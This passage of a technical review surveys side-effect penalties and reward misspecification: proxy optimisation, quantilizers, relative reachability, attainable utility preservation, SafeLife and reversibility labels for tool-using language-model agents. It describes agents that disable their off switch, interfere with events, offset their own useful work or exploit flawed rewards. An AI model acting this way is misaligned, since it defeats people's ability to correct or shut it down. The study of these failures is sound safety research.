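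A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible state keeps some missing feature above its minimum. It guarantees that optimising the proxy falls short of the best outcome, though the result may still improve on the present. For the town at (2, 8), the agent ends 1.31 below the best outcome and 1.08 below the starting point. On Neth's account, working out people's true utility and optimising that instead would be worth giving up as much as 1.31 in utility.

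### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if the neglected feature competes for a resource. Suppose the town's air quality depends only on the wind and stays at 8 whatever the factories do, while output can still rise to 10. Maximising output then raises utility from 4.24 to 5.99. The model excludes this case by assuming that increasing any feature always uses some of the resource. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the result depends heavily on such assumptions and that readers could easily miss this. Protecting a vase on the robot's shortest route does conflict with speed, but the vase can break only once, so the harm is limited.

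Harm also depends on how far the agent pursues its objective. Any agent that stops before (8, 2) leaves the town better off than it was. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for instance, would probably just fall over. A highly capable agent causes a catastrophe under the same conditions, but the right limit on its capability gives results that are both safe and valuable. They also note that most published examples of agents exploiting flawed rewards have been benign.

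Statistical work on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, also finds that more optimisation is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the true goal as the proxy plus an error, and examines how the goal changes among options with ever higher proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimisation stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the expected value of the goal falls without limit. A neglected feature that can fall without limit is one possible source of such errors.

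A designer can limit optimisation with a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of its options. Suppose the town's agent considers every way to spend the full budget, ranks them by output, and picks at random from the top tenth. With square roots, average utility is 3.75, compared with 3.16 for the maximiser. With logarithms, it is 1.25, whereas the maximiser's loss has no limit. Picking from the top half gives 4.22 with square roots and 2.61 with logarithms, both close to the starting values.

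*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) favours such designs over relying on training alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) disagrees, arguing that holding back all of an agent's planning would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safeguard. In the town, picking from the top half gives an average output of 7.5 instead of 10. How serious that loss is depends on whether anyone needed the extra output.

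The argument also changes if the goal is a fixed target. The SatisfIA project, led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents to meet set aspirations instead of maximising. Suppose the content recommender only has to reach a combined total of 6 for ad revenue and engagement quality. It can do so with 3 of each, which uses 18 of the 100 units and leaves enough for 6.4 each of diversity and well-being. Total utility could then be as high as 18.8, compared with 14.1 under maximisation.

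A fixed target removes the agent's incentive to lower diversity and well-being, but gives it no reason to keep them up. The recommender meets its target just as well if both fall to zero. Much also depends on how the designer defines the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that meet targets on average. With a single measure, the agent chooses one action freely, then randomizes between it and another that brings the expected total back into the target range. But meeting a target on average does not rule out extreme outcomes. In the town, producing either 2 or 10 units with equal probability meets an average target of 6, but half the time it leaves no clean air.

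### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to keep every feature missing from the proxy at its starting value. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. The town at (2, 8) has no spare budget, so its agent could do nothing. If the town started at (2, 6) with two units unspent, the agent could raise output to 4 and utility from 3.86 to 4.45. The reward would have to include the features that the proxy ignores, and they acknowledge that this is hard when the features are numerous and unknown. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that keeping these features fixed may not even be desirable in a changing world. If the height of a growing tree is not in the proxy, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree back.

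The second remedy is to let a person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might wreck a missing feature for a tiny gain before the person can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers a feature only as much as it must to improve the proxy. They also define a feature's sensitivity as the utility people gain per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy covers the most sensitive features, small improvements in the proxy raise true utility.

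At (2, 8), spending on output adds utility at a rate of 0.35 per unit, compared with 0.18 for air quality, so output is the right proxy. The rates are equal at (5, 5), where the person should switch the robot off. For a town that starts at (8, 2), air quality would be the right proxy. The method works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and does not interfere with the updates.

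With more than two features, the person can combine the remedies by putting the most and least sensitive features in the proxy and having the robot hold the others fixed. Repeating this leads to the best feasible state, under further assumptions about the shape of U and C.

The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that finding the most sensitive features requires knowing people's true utility, and that a designer who knew it could give it to the robot. Neth makes a similar objection and suggests a less demanding procedure called "chill optimization". The designer runs the best available proxy, stops when things start to get worse, and then looks for a better one. This does not guarantee the best outcome, but the designer only has to judge whether life is improving. Even that can be hard, since harm may appear late or have other causes.

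### What this means for a learned reward

A feature whose learned weight is zero is missing from the proxy in the theorem's sense, whether the cause was uninformative data, a sparsity penalty or a mask. The theorem therefore applies even if the reward was learned from people and includes most of the features, as long as it omits one that people value. But the theorem describes the limit of optimisation, so a designer cannot use it to predict how soon a particular agent would start to do harm, or whether the agent would ever be capable enough to do much harm.

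A non-zero weight is not always enough either. If the learner gives air quality half the weight of output, the reward is x + 0.5y. Moving a unit of budget from air to output still adds 0.5 to the reward, so the agent still ends at (10, 0). When the budget is a simple sum, an agent maximizing a linear reward spends everything on the feature with the largest weight, even if that weight is only slightly larger than the others. If the reward had the right shape but the same wrong weight, √x + 0.5√y, the agent would stop at (8, 2), where people are exactly as well off as at the start. The usual linear form can therefore do serious damage even when no feature is missing.

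Misjudging a single state can be enough to make an agent pursue the worst outcome. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches, and the trains crash if both turn. The agent's values match people's for three of the four possible settings, but it gives the crash the highest value. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a proxy can be wrong about just one state and still lead to the worst outcome when optimised. The proof shows that such a proxy can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

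A small reward in the wrong place can also be harmful. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the true reward is a large number M at a final goal, and the learned reward wrongly adds M/20 at an intermediate state on the way to it. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a very long time before it can earn anything again, so under the learned reward it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate state forever.

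More data could correct errors like these, but the amount needed may be impractical. Marklund and colleagues measure how much information a proxy reward contains about the true one, and people must supply at least that much. In the complex environments they model, making a fixed objective safe for a highly capable agent would take more information than people could practically supply, including when a neural network learns the objective from people's choices.

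## Penalising lost options: relative reachability

A designer can combine any reward, even one that gives vases no weight, with a general impact penalty, which penalises the agent for changing things, as long as the agent's model of the world still records whether the vase is whole. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures change by lost options. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole, and the penalty essentially counts the states the robot can no longer reach.

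### Reward minus impact

At every step the agent receives

r − β·d(s; b),

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the state the agent has just reached, and b is the baseline, the state with which the designer compares it. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two. The designer chooses the scale β, which is unrelated to the β in the model of human choice.

As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a robot forbidden to make irreversible changes could never make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. If irreversible changes are penalised instead, the robot can still make one when the gain on the task is large enough. A penalty large enough to stop it from breaking a vase for the small gain of a shortcut can still be small enough to let it make the omelette.

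### Counting the states that are left

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this is just the probability of ever getting to y under the best policy. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9 and a state eleven steps away has 0.31. The discounted version therefore also penalises damage that the agent could repair, because the repair takes time.

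The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s; b), which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Relative reachability looks at every state instead:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0), with the sum over all states y.

|S| is the number of states. Each term is the amount by which y has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

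Suppose a robot can stand in three positions in a room and knock over two vases. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. With γ = 1 and both vases whole, the robot can reach all 12. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 6 states in which that vase is whole, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 6/12 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses 9 states, and the penalty is 9/12 = 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases because the robot can't return to a state with two whole vases, so an unreachability penalty gives it no reason to spare the second vase once it has broken the first.

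If going round the first vase lowers the agent's reward by 2 and the penalty is applied once, β must exceed 4 for the detour to be worthwhile, since 4 × 0.5 = 2. Once the first vase has broken, breaking the second adds a loss of only 0.25, so β must exceed 8 to justify a detour of the same length.

Each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, because half as many states remain to lose. The total penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues object to unreachability because it penalises one broken vase as much as a hundred, but their own measure does only a little better here. They suggest giving each state its own weight, since people care much more about reaching some states than others.

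The scale also has an upper limit. If an omelette is worth 10 and making it cuts off half the states, the agent will make it only if β is below 20, so any value between 4 and 20 gives the right behaviour in both cases. If the omelette is worth 1.5, β would have to be both below 3 and above 4, which is impossible. Designers often start with a high scale and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that if the useful range is narrow, a single step can skip it and turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed scale of a related penalty with one that adjusts while the agent is running, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

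### Three baselines

The baseline describes what would happen by default, whether or not that is good. It is used to separate what the agent causes from what would have happened anyway.

The obvious baseline is the starting state, and it works well if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues use a small test, the sushi environment, to show what goes wrong otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach an unrelated goal square, and can take the sushi off the belt on the way without losing any time. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state, so when the human eats it, many states become unreachable and the agent is penalised. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

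The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalised for it. But this baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work. In a second test, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after the rescue, states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than they would have been, and the discounted measure gives a small penalty at every step. The agent has already collected its reward, so it avoids further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

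The third option, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for the last step. Once the vase is off the belt, that becomes the new default, and breaking the vase would only add a penalty. The agent is penalised once for each change, as in the example with the detour. Under the other two baselines, the penalty recurs for as long as the difference lasts, so with five steps left in the episode, a β of just over 0.8 would be enough to protect the first vase.

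Stepwise comparison misses delayed effects, however. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a moving belt. One step later the vase is still whole and the agent could still take it off, so nothing has been lost. When the vase later breaks, the vase on the belt in the comparison world breaks too, so the agent is never penalised.

Inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards, fix this. The designer runs one from the current state and one from the baseline, and compares reachability at each step of the two, giving the k-th future step a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the vase will break two steps from now and γ is 0.9, the steps from the break onwards have a total weight of 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent receives 81% of the full penalty when it puts the vase on the belt. Comparing the two simulations at only one chosen future step needs less computation, but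 misses anything that happens later.

### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues first proposed relative reachability in June 2018 and added their comparison of baselines and measures in the revised version of March 2019. The comparison used gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. Besides the sushi and vase boards, it included one on which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

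They also tested attainable utility, which is used in AUP. It measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach states. Some versions of the measures penalised only decreases, and others penalised any change. The table lists the faults each combination produced.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box in corner | Box in corner, offsetting | Box in corner |
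| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box in corner | Box in corner | Box in corner |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Interference | Offsetting | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | Interference | None | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, any change | Interference | Offsetting | None |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Interference | Offsetting in some runs | None |
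| Attainable utility, any change | Interference | Offsetting | None |

Unreachability avoids interference on the sushi board, but only because the penalty doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum.

Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only decreases also has no faults in the table when combined with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt loses no options, so there is nothing to offset. But this combination failed another test, in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under every version of relative reachability or attainable utility that counted only decreases, and left it alone under the versions that counted any change. Counting any change,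 however, also discourages improvements. Krakovna and colleagues did not run their version of the stepwise baseline on this test because their method for computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment.

These results are good evidence about which incentives each formula creates, but only weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. For each penalty, the researchers tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who had that measure would have little need for the penalty. An agent with no penalty also did well on two of the three boards, scoring 0.8 out of 1 on sushi and 0.98 on the vase, because those boards test for faults that a penalty can introduce. Only the box board tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect that would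 otherwise occur.

The exact computation doesn't scale either, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other state. The room with two vases has 144 pairs of states, but with twenty vases it would have about 3 million states and ten trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states instead.

### Closing the door

The 2018 paper treats all offsetting as a fault and favours the stepwise baseline for that reason. Krakovna later changed her mind. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2020), she gives the example of an agent that has to go to the shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, strangers may come in. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses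 a version in which the wind blows in and knocks over a vase.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the damage. Closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty, because once the agent is outside, the default is an open door and a vase about to fall. With the inaction baseline, the comparison world still has a closed door and a whole vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

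In a second example, with higher stakes, a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means driving through the light. The stepwise agent was already penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so it has no further incentive to brake. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier written on low-impact AI, commented on Vika's post that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time.

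Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, and a formula based only on states and baselines does not distinguish them. Opening the door was a means to the task, whereas keeping the vase whole was its purpose. Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to handle the vase. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is whole, instead of once for taking it off the belt, it loses future reward by breaking the vase. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that the original reward had been poorly designed in any case. In an early version of the board, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect more reward, until she changed the layout to prevent it.

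Such a reward is hard to write for larger tasks. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of an agent that develops a cure for cancer. The patients then live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, and all of these effects are departures from the world in which the agent did nothing. Krakovna agreed that it is difficult to specify every good consequence in the reward, and said she had no good answer. One option is to reset the baseline whenever the agent completes a task, so that its good results become part of the default. This works only if rewards are rare and the agent gets them for actually completing a task.

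Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is complete. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm in those states. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model of the environment to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and exempting only those from offsetting. The approach requires such a model, and so far it covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

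### Side effects as lost future tasks

The 2020 paper also gives relative reachability a firmer basis. Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same environment. If the robot breaks the vase while crossing the room, nobody can ask it to put flowers in the vase afterwards. The researchers therefore add a reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, treating every state as an equally likely goal.

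On its own, this reward causes interference, since an agent that wants to keep every future task possible has a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it. To prevent that, the method compares the real agent with a hypothetical reference agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if the reference agent could complete it too, and only once both would have finished. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the credit is γ to the power of the larger number. The shortfall from what the reference agent could get alone is max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0), which is the term used in relative reachability. In deterministic environments, the two methods create the same incentives.

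The paper also formally defines an incentive to interfere. An agent has one if some policy would earn more than the default policy when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the added reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments. Random environments are harder to handle. If a person has a 10% probability of coming in to eat the sushi, the agent should leave it for them when they are coming, but destroying it when they are not is still a side effect. Comparing the agent with an average over the two cases blurs this distinction. The paper's solution is to hold the random numbers fixed in a simulation, which has no clear counterpart in the real world.

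The experiments added harder boards, on which an agent collects coins with two or three boxes in the way. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent whose added reward depends only on being able to return to the start loses that reward whatever it does. It ruined the position of every box, as did an agent with no added reward. An exact version of the future-task method caused no side effects on the vase, box and two-box boards, but ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural-network approximation ran on all the boards but was less reliable, averaging 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

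The researchers set the scale to the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural network. A designer could choose the scale the same way without knowing what people want beyond the task.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Every baseline that depends on inaction assumes that doing nothing is harmless. That is usually true for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that letting go of the controls of a car on a motorway would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that if the baseline is to stop acting at the current moment, then for a car on a winding road the baseline is always a crash. Hardly any states are reachable after a crash, so almost nothing the agent does counts as a loss by comparison, and it could spill coffee all over the seats without penalty. The inaction baseline has the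 same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

A safer default, such as following the road, would solve this for cars. But an expert has to design it for each kind of task, which brings back some of the manual work the penalty was meant to avoid. A comment on Krakovna's post suggests training a deliberately simple policy and comparing the agent with it. A gridworld has an explicit no-op, an action that does nothing for one step, but Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is not so well defined in the real world.

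Rollouts have a related weakness, because they assume the agent stops acting after its current move. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it can't prepare for its landing, so it is penalised for a fall it would have avoided. They recommend simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

They also worry about chaotic environments, where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. A robot may change the weather weeks later just by moving around. If the penalty covers such changes, a high β stops the robot from moving at all, while a β low enough to let it move may also be too low to prevent serious harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalised for more of them. One possible remedy, which goes back to Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of single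 courses of events. The robot's movements change which weather occurs but hardly change how likely each kind of weather is. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this in practice.

### Reversibility labels for AI agents

In 2026 several groups applied the idea of reversibility to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools that edit files, send email or make payments. Such an agent has a fixed set of tools, so people can label how reversible each one is in advance instead of computing reachability between states. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. The agent can exactly undo the creation of a file, and it can cancel a booked ticket for a fee, but it can't take back a settled payment. Their motivation is close to the idea of future tasks. If a user changes the instructions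 halfway through, actions that the agent can't undo limit what it can still deliver, however well it plans.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a filter that looks for a way to undo each of an agent's tool calls before allowing it. The filter scores the undo sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. They tested it with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. On the airline tasks, the filter raised average task reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but lowered it for the two strongest. On the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse. Task reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. They did not measure how much harm the filter prevented.

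Part of that drawback was predictable from the omelette example, since a filter that blocks irreversible actions outright does so regardless of the task's value. Scoring by the weakest step also brings back the flaw in unreachability, because deleting one file without a backup and deleting a whole archive both score 0.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, cite relative reachability as a precedent and propose five classes:

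| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on anything outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible, including anything disclosed to outsiders | Never act alone |

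As a precaution, an unlabelled tool counts as R4 unless a trusted source describes its effects. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, already lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the specification treats these marks as advisory. These marks also cannot express R2.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, 115 of them as R4, but the labels are still drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the registry, and most of the others were higher. The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the system would have stopped to request approval. It would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires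 approval before any write. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. It would have stopped the 11 additional harmful actions because it treats web requests as a way to leak data that the agent has already read.

In their recovery experiments, as on the sushi board, restoring an earlier state could also undo changes the agent hadn't made. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. Likewise, deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look as it had at the start, but also deleted a row that someone had since added.

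## Conservative agency: preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises any change in how well an agent could pursue goals other than its task, whereas relative reachability counts the states the agent can still reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes writing a reward function as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct whatever went wrong. A better reward solves the problem if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but comes too late if the robot wrecks expensive equipment. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward. Because nobody has written that reward yet, AUP protects the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals instead.

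### The formula

The designer supplies n auxiliary rewards. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. At every step the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|, with the sum over the n auxiliary rewards.

R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent estimates how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals, but never pursues them.

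Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, the second of which requires an intact vase. After a no-op, it could earn rewards of 5, 8 and 2 on these goals. Smashing through the vase earns 2 on the task but reduces the reward available on the second goal from 8 to 3. Going around the vase earns 1 on the task and reduces the reward available on the second goal only to 7.5, because the robot ends up a little further from the vase.

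| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary values | Average change | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 5, 8, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smash | 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0.33 | −9.67 |
| Detour | 1 | 5, 7.5, 2 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.83 | −0.17 |

The detour beats smashing once λ exceeds 0.67. Above 6, even the detour costs more than it earns, and the robot does nothing.

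The 2019 version divides the summed change by the total of the auxiliary values after a no-op (15 here) instead of by the number of goals, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change the penalty. On the boards Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could earn nothing more on any auxiliary goal and the penalty was exactly λ. The goal was worth 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.

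### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in a robot's abilities as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. Suppose people are about to switch the robot off. After a no-op it can earn nothing, so its three auxiliary values are all 0. If it disables the switch, they are 5, 8 and 2, an average change of 5. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, so the robot would still gain by disabling the switch and finishing its task.

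Comparing the two actions only one step ahead can miss this. In the paper's example, the single auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With a discount of 0.996, disabling it now is worth 250. Waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is 1 instead of 250. Inaction rollouts solve this because they simulate the agent doing nothing throughout, which ends in shutdown.

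### Why random goals might be enough

Different goals often require the same things. A factory machine can make many kinds of widget, so breaking it sets back many goals, probably including the correct one. If that holds in general, the auxiliary goals don't need to contain any information about what people want. Turner and colleagues tested this with auxiliary goals that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1.

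The room with two vases and 12 states shows how this could work. For a very patient robot, the value of a random reward depends almost entirely on the best state it can reach and stay in. Breaking one vase makes 6 states unreachable, and the best state is among them with probability ½. One random reward therefore has a ½ chance of failing to detect the damage, and the chance that five all fail is 1 in 32. In the experiments, five random rewards were enough.

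The same reasoning suggests that random goals can miss damage people care about. If some damage cuts off only 1% of the states, a random reward reflects it about 1% of the time, and a set of 30 would miss it completely about three times in four, even if people care a great deal about those states. Random goals protect what people value only if it depends on the same things as most other goals do.

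Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. AUP with rollouts behaved as intended in all five, including by leaving the off switch alone. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and a penalty only on lost reachability, failed in two. It disabled the off switch in one and put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt in the other. But Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on any change in reachability. The results are therefore evidence for those two design choices, not for using random goals instead of reachability. AUP's clearer advantage is that it takes less computation, since it needs one value function for each auxiliary goal, while relative reachability needs the reachability of every state from every other.

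### SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a test suite with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die each turn depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for making grey cells in marked areas on the "append" tasks, and for removing red cells on the "prune" task. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

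Random rewards for individual states would be far too hard to learn in an environment this large, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward. After the agent had acted at random for 100,000 steps, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce each observed frame to one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could maximise this number and 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, and no part of the procedure referred to green cells.

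The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a simpler penalty on every cell that differs from its starting value.

| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's task reward | State-change penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Higher | Side effects also low, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
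| append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty did well on side effects because three of the tasks are static. Their cells change only when the agent disturbs them, so penalising every change also protects the green ones. On append-spawn, some cells keep producing new yellow cells at random, so the world drifts from its starting state whatever the agent does. The agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically there, while AUP had its clearest success.

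AUP also gave the agent more freedom to move things it could put back. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on the penalty for reversible changes. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two states' values on any auxiliary goal differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the discount of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this limit is 1.97 for k = 2, compared with 33.3 for changes the agent cannot reverse. The agent therefore incurs only a small penalty for shifting a crate, but may incur a larger one if it wedges the crate in a corner.

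A penalty cannot raise the task reward of a perfect optimiser, so the 111% must reflect how the agents learned. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards the task, since the penalised agent also learned faster. They don't know why one auxiliary reward was enough, but they guess that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most rewards, so almost any reward would work. Using more than two auxiliary rewards worked poorly, although adding more had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. A random projection of the image, used in place of the autoencoder, cut side effects by 48% on append-spawn but only slightly elsewhere.

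These results are the best evidence that a penalty with no information about human preferences can protect something people care about in a large environment. But they varied between sets of levels, and the main comparison tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. In a separate test on append-still-easy, side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels, although the AUP agent still caused fewer than the unpenalised agent at every setting.

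### Setting λ

Turner and colleagues interpret λ as roughly how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be, but this doesn't determine what value to use. In SafeLife, they tuned the settings on the append-still-easy task and used them on all four tasks. They gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, because an agent that faces the full penalty too early learns to do nothing. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and above that it stopped moving entirely.

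*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ from experience. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations α, and after each step the method changes λ by η·(loss − α), where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when 5% of steps are violations, which is the rate the designer chose. The method also replaces the auxiliary values with scores from any set of evaluators, and it penalizes an action for every score that differs from that of a cautious default action.

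In one test, a language model played a text adventure while five weaker models scored its options for concerns such as harm and honesty. Without a penalty, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target rate of 10%, the violation rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. With a target of 5%, they fell to 6.2% and 39.5. Always choosing the safest option earned a slightly lower reward of 35.0.

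The guarantee applies to the long run. In the vase example, the robot stops acting once λ reaches 6. If λ starts at 0 with η = 0.1, the proven limit after 1,000 steps is still 6.1 percentage points above the target. The method is therefore poorly suited to rare catastrophes, as the paper acknowledges. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but someone has to recognise each violation when it occurs. Random auxiliary goals were meant to remove the need to recognise harm.

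### Rewarding future tasks

The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues, which they derived from the idea that people may later want something else done, is a close relative of AUP. It pays the agent for keeping options open instead of charging it for changing them. In its basic form, the agent receives an extra

β · D(s) · Σ F(i)·Vᵢ(s), with the sum over possible future tasks i.

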